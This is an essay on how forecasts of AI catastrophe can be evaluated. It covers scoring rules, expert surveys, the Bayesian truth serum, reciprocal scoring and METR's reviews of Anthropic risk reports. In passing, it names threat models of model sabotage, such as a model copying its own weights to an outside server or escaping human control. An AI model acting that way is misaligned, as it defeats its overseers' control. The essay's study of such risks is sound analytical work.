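Public databases raise a different problem, because their categories may not match the event in the forecast. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which labels the news of Anthropic's August report an "incident or hazard". An evaluator who counted such entries would treat the publication of a risk estimate as one of the harms being estimated.

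Safety benchmarks measure harm only indirectly. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely on the share of tests a model passes or fails. They object to calling these shares probabilities of unsafe behaviour, and note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity.

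As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, this gives about 1 in 90,000 messages for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, a much larger difference than between the two refusal rates, 98% and 85%. (Their table has a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their own inputs.) An evaluator could score the adjusted figures against logs of real conversations, as OpenAI's researchers did with their own forecasts.

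### Catastrophes that happen once

If a catastrophe would leave nobody to score forecasts, they can only be scored for years in which it didn't happen. In each of those years, a forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01, while one who gives it 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The log score would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty if extinction happened, but nobody would be left to calculate it. Scoring only the years that people survive selects on the outcome, so forecasters get the best score by reporting zero, whatever the true risk.

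Abaluck suggests that regulators would need to act immediately if the risk of extinction within a year exceeded 10%. No one could use a record of such forecasts to show that they are accurate. If the regulator acts and humanity survives, the forecast may have been right, or there may never have been any danger.

A catastrophe that people survive gives an evaluator only one outcome to score forecasts against. If an engineered pandemic killed a million people, a forecaster who had said 20% would have given that outcome ten times the probability of one who had said 2%. But governments and developers would then change their rules, so the next forecast would be about different conditions. Evidence about such events accumulates slowly, and much of it would be out of date by the time evaluators had it.

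A probability that no outcome can score still matters. A regulator who has to allow or forbid a release acts as if the risk were below or above some level, even if no one states a figure. Stating one at least lets other people examine the assumptions behind it and see what would change the decision.

Anthropic's estimate of sabotage risk, which the company gives in words, combines most of these obstacles. The company is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Even if the sabotage and the catastrophe both happened, nobody could tell from that single outcome whether the chance had been 2% or 3%. Anthropic therefore looks at eight pathways that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. People could observe and count events like that, but they would still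 have to argue about how much each one raises the chance of a catastrophe.

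## Substitutes for missing outcomes

When nobody can observe the harm a developer is estimating, an evaluator can still test the parts of the calculation that do have outcomes, compare the estimate with other experts' answers, look at the forecaster's record on easier questions, or ask an outsider to review the reasoning. Any of these checks can expose a bad estimate, but an estimate can pass all of them and still be wrong.

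### Breaking a loss into factors

An expected loss is easier to examine as a product of four factors:

expected loss = exposure × P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity

Suppose people use a model 100 million times a year, it fails dangerously in one use in a million, one failure in 100 leads to harm, and each harm costs $1 million on average. The developer should then expect 100 failures, one harm and a loss of $1 million a year.

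The developer can count the uses and, with good monitoring, the failures. If the estimated failure rate is right and failures are independent, there will be between about 80 and 120 failures in 95% of years. If the true rate were ten times higher, the developer could detect it within weeks.

The probability of harm and its severity are harder to check, because harm usually happens outside the developer's systems. If one failure in 10 leads to harm instead of one in 100, the expected loss is $10 million, but the failure count is the same. A tenfold error in severity has the same effect. Good records of harm would eventually reveal these errors for common, moderate harms, but not for catastrophes. If one failure in a million leads to a harm costing $10 billion, the expected loss is again $1 million a year, but the harm occurs about once in 10,000 years.

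Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, applies the same breakdown to a single use of a system and asks for separate evidence for each factor. The evidence for the probability of harm given failure comes from tests that stage a failure and check whether the safeguards contain it. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that at most one failure in a million gets past the safeguards would take about 3 million staged failures, all contained. The tests also don't show what happens to people after a failure gets through.

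Srivastava describes the formula as an identity, not a validated forecasting model. The formula covers only harm that follows from a technical failure. Misuse needs a separate calculation because a model that does what a criminal asks may cause harm without a technical failure.

Multiplying uncertain estimates also widens the range of error. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its estimate of the probability of harm is within a factor of ten of the truth, and equally sure about its estimate of severity. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the 90% range for the product extends to a factor of 26 in each direction. If both errors come from the same mistaken belief about safeguards, the range extends to a factor of 100.

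### Filling the factors from benchmarks and experts

The research organisation SaferAI has the most developed method for filling in such factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it in six steps, using cyberattacks as the main example.

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into factors, from the number of attackers to the damage, with a separate chance of success for each stage.
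3. Estimate their values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI adds, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each value would change at a given benchmark score.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and combine them into a distribution of losses.

For the cyberattack models, nine security experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. A typical estimate was the probability that a given attacker completes a given stage of an attack with help from an AI model that can solve hacking tasks up to a stated difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

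The benchmark results are measurements, so an evaluator could score forecasts of them. The link from a benchmark result to a successful attack is based on the experts' judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI for validating the models. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk.

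They also argue that numbers make a risk model easier to refute. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures don't rise, someone can review what went wrong. Whether a claim can be refuted this way depends on how the developer words it. One of their examples is 90% confidence that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which no year's losses can confirm or refute. They also propose claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", which an evaluator can score.

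### Asking for the total directly

Experts might give better estimates if someone described the model to them and asked directly how much damage it would cause in a year. They may know much more about the model than its benchmark scores show. They can also allow for things that the list of factors leaves out, such as defenders improving their security as losses grow.

Attackers react too, because a profitable attack attracts imitators. SaferAI's cyberattack models treat the factors as independent, so they can't account for this. Suppose that half of all years have 10 attacks costing $1 million each, and the other half have 100 attacks costing $10 million each. Multiplying the average number of attacks, 55, by the average cost across years, $5.5 million, gives $302.5 million, but the average annual loss is $505 million.

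The argument for estimating factors separately is that narrow questions are easier to think about. Two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, whereas a question about one stage of one attack leaves less room for misunderstanding. The factors also show where a safeguard would reduce the loss most. But experts who agree on every narrow question can still disagree about the total if they disagree about which factors belong in the model.

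The objection seems right about the total, because leaving out one factor can matter more than estimating all the others carefully. An evaluator could ask for both versions and score them against the next year's losses, at least for the kinds of attack that insurers or the police record.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected direct estimates from 272 experts, who answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing what others had written. They estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. For dangerous capabilities it was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval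 from 16.9% to 26.4%.

That interval describes uncertainty about the average expert opinion. It would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong by a factor of ten. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

Even without outcomes, an evaluator can check whether such estimates are consistent with each other, although consistent estimates can still all be too high or too low. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 85%. If the risks overlap heavily, so that one disaster would count under many headings, the chance could be not much above 21.5%. Asking the same experts for the probability of any AI catastrophe would show whether they meant independent or overlapping risks, and some might lower their estimates once they saw the total.

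### Scoring against other people's answers

If an outcome is missing but many experts are available, an evaluator can score each expert against the others. The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. As Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, explains, the method rewards answers that turn out to be surprisingly common compared with those predictions. The reward for an answer is

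ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Each respondent also gets a separate log score for their own prediction, measured against the actual shares. Higher is better for these scores, unlike the penalties used so far.

Honesty can earn a higher reward because people can infer something about others' opinions from their own. Suppose some experts have seen evidence that worries them about a disaster. Everyone knows that the share who have seen it is either 60% or 20%, and that both were equally likely initially. An expert who has seen the evidence puts a 75% chance on the higher share and predicts that 50% will say they are worried. An expert who hasn't seen it predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the rewards are as follows.

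| Answer | Reward if 60% have seen the evidence | Reward if 20% have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Not worried | −0.34 | 0.24 |

Experts can expect a higher reward for honesty than for lying, even if nobody finds out whether the disaster happens. A worried expert can expect 0.11 for saying so and −0.19 for denying it, while an expert who isn't worried can expect 0.05 for honesty and −0.28 for lying.

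This works only if there are many respondents, they start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and each expects most of the others to be honest. Trout adds that their predictions must come from their own information and not from a recent survey. If a newspaper has just reported that 40% of experts are worried, everyone predicts 40%. If that figure turns out to be right, both answers score zero, so an honest answer scores no better than a dishonest one.

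Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, favour a simpler method called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly assign forecasters with good records to two teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other team's forecasts. A team can find out within days how well it predicted the other team's 25-year forecast of an engineered pandemic.

Forecasters are meant to work out the most plausible answer because they expect the other team to do the same, but agreement on a false answer can be just as stable. Suppose every forecaster privately believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance, but expects the other team to say 1% because that figure is well known. Under squared error, a forecaster who reports 1% gets a penalty of 0, while one who reports their actual belief of 10% gets 0.0081. Nobody can do better by changing only their own report,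 so this is an equilibrium. So is everyone reporting 0%, or everyone reporting 50%. The truth serum has the same weakness. If all respondents say they aren't worried and predict that everyone else will say so too, a lone dissenter gains nothing, because nobody else gives the dissenting answer.

Karger and colleagues propose ground rules to make two unwanted equilibria, collusion and low-effort guessing, impractical or unattractive. They would trust the scores only if these proved useful in other ways, such as by reducing noise in the estimates or helping to predict real events. They therefore suggest pairing each long-term question about the world with a question about the other team's answer to it, so that someone can eventually compare accuracy on the two.

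No ground rule can remove a mistake that both teams share. If everyone has read the same papers and those papers understate the risk, the teams will honestly agree on a figure that is too low. Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using information that only they have. If a forecaster has seen a secret test result that raises their own estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%, their best prediction of the other team's median is still 1%.

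*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, tested whether respondents who were better at predicting their peers' answers also held different views. This skill, measured on only two questions, was largely unrelated to most beliefs about digital minds, though the better predictors did expect large populations of digital minds to grow faster. The researchers warn that predicting peers well may only require guessing who took the survey.

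### Pricing AI risk with a survey

Trout would use the Bayesian truth serum to set the fees for a compulsory government programme that indemnifies developers against disasters too large for private insurers. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey would supply their probabilities. The respondents would include independent experts and the developers.

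Trout says that the American nuclear power programme, by comparison, set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum output by a fixed rate. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. A fee based on estimated risk would reward any precaution that the respondents knew about and thought effective.

A developer can lower its fee by reporting a low risk. Suppose the survey covers a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, all 100 respondents believe its probability is 0.1%, and the fee is the average estimate times the cost, or $1 billion. A developer that reports 0% instead lowers the average to 0.099% and saves $10 million. In the earlier example, a worried expert lost about 0.30 points by lying. If the developer lost the same number of points, each point would have to be worth more than $33 million for the developer to do better by reporting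 honestly.

Trout suggests either raising the rewards dramatically or leaving a developer's own answer out when calculating its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answer can't lower its own fee but still affects what its competitors pay. Trout considers this useful because it makes coordinated underreporting harder to sustain. It could also tempt developers to exaggerate. The proposal includes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers, a ban on participants running their own expert surveys just beforehand, and a large majority of respondents with no conflict of interest.

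These safeguards deal with dishonesty better than with ignorance. One of Trout's main arguments is that developers could reveal what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself. That works best when several respondents know similar things. If only one developer has seen an alarming test result, it expects few others to give a high estimate, and it expects everyone to predict that few will. High and low estimates would then earn it about the same, so it would give a low one to get lower fees. Trout considers the theory sound but calls for more tests of how well the truth serum works in practice.

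### Track records on questions that resolve

Forecasters who disagree about a catastrophe can also answer questions that will resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about both catastrophes and nearer-term events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that it had 170 participants, half experts on the risks and half superforecasters, people with strong records in short-term forecasting tournaments. They debated 59 questions, often for dozens of hours, and could update their forecasts after reading those of other groups. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and sometimes also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

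Saeri and colleagues report that participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Nobody can score that estimate, but the near-term questions make it possible to check whether the more accurate forecasters were also more worried.

A lack of correlation would be weak evidence that skill and worry are unrelated. With 170 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of extinction risk were 0.25, but only 30% of the variation in near-term scores reflected skill and the rest was luck, the expected correlation with the scores would be about 0.14. The observed correlation would then fall short of significance more than half the time.

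A clear correlation would also be hard to interpret. People who are good at predicting next year's benchmark results may have no special insight into whether advanced AI would escape human control. They may also share views for social reasons, such as working at the same few organisations.

Near-term questions are most informative when the two sides answer them differently. Suppose worried forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. The worried group sees a 60% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030, and the sceptics see a 30% chance. A reader who trusts both groups equally starts with an average catastrophe estimate of about 5%. If the warning sign appears, the reader should give the worried group's estimate twice as much weight as the sceptics', which raises the average to 6.7%. If it doesn't, the average falls to 3.7%.

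Several such questions can provide much stronger evidence than one, provided they aren't all versions of the same question. Karger and colleagues therefore look for groups of early signs that are strongly related to the long-term outcome but only weakly to each other. Someone still has to judge how strongly each sign is related to a catastrophe that has never happened, and forecasters who predict every sign correctly could still get that judgment wrong.

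### Reviewing the argument

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, even if there is no outcome to check the conclusion against. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. The clearest example of inadequate support is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR judged each main claim separately on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it.

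The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%, so METR concluded that these answers were compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%.

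Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It treated the miscount as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

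METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the survey. The title referred to the safety level that the survey was meant to rule in or out, and in the table with the key question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Following up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk could also have lowered the results, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

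Some of the problems were in the argument rather than the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, without giving an explicit reason. It also considered only full automation, and METR replied that if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still set the direction, progress could speed up enough to create the same dangers.

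METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Part of METR's confidence therefore came from an outcome. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and either an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage. Percentages would also have allowed Anthropic to score its employees' estimates three months later, if it had defined a test for replacing a researcher.

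A reviewer with access to private documents can also notice when a public summary leaves out uncertainty. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

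A review depends on what the developer lets the reviewer see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both this review and the February one, but it redacted nothing from either.

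Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had much wider access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.
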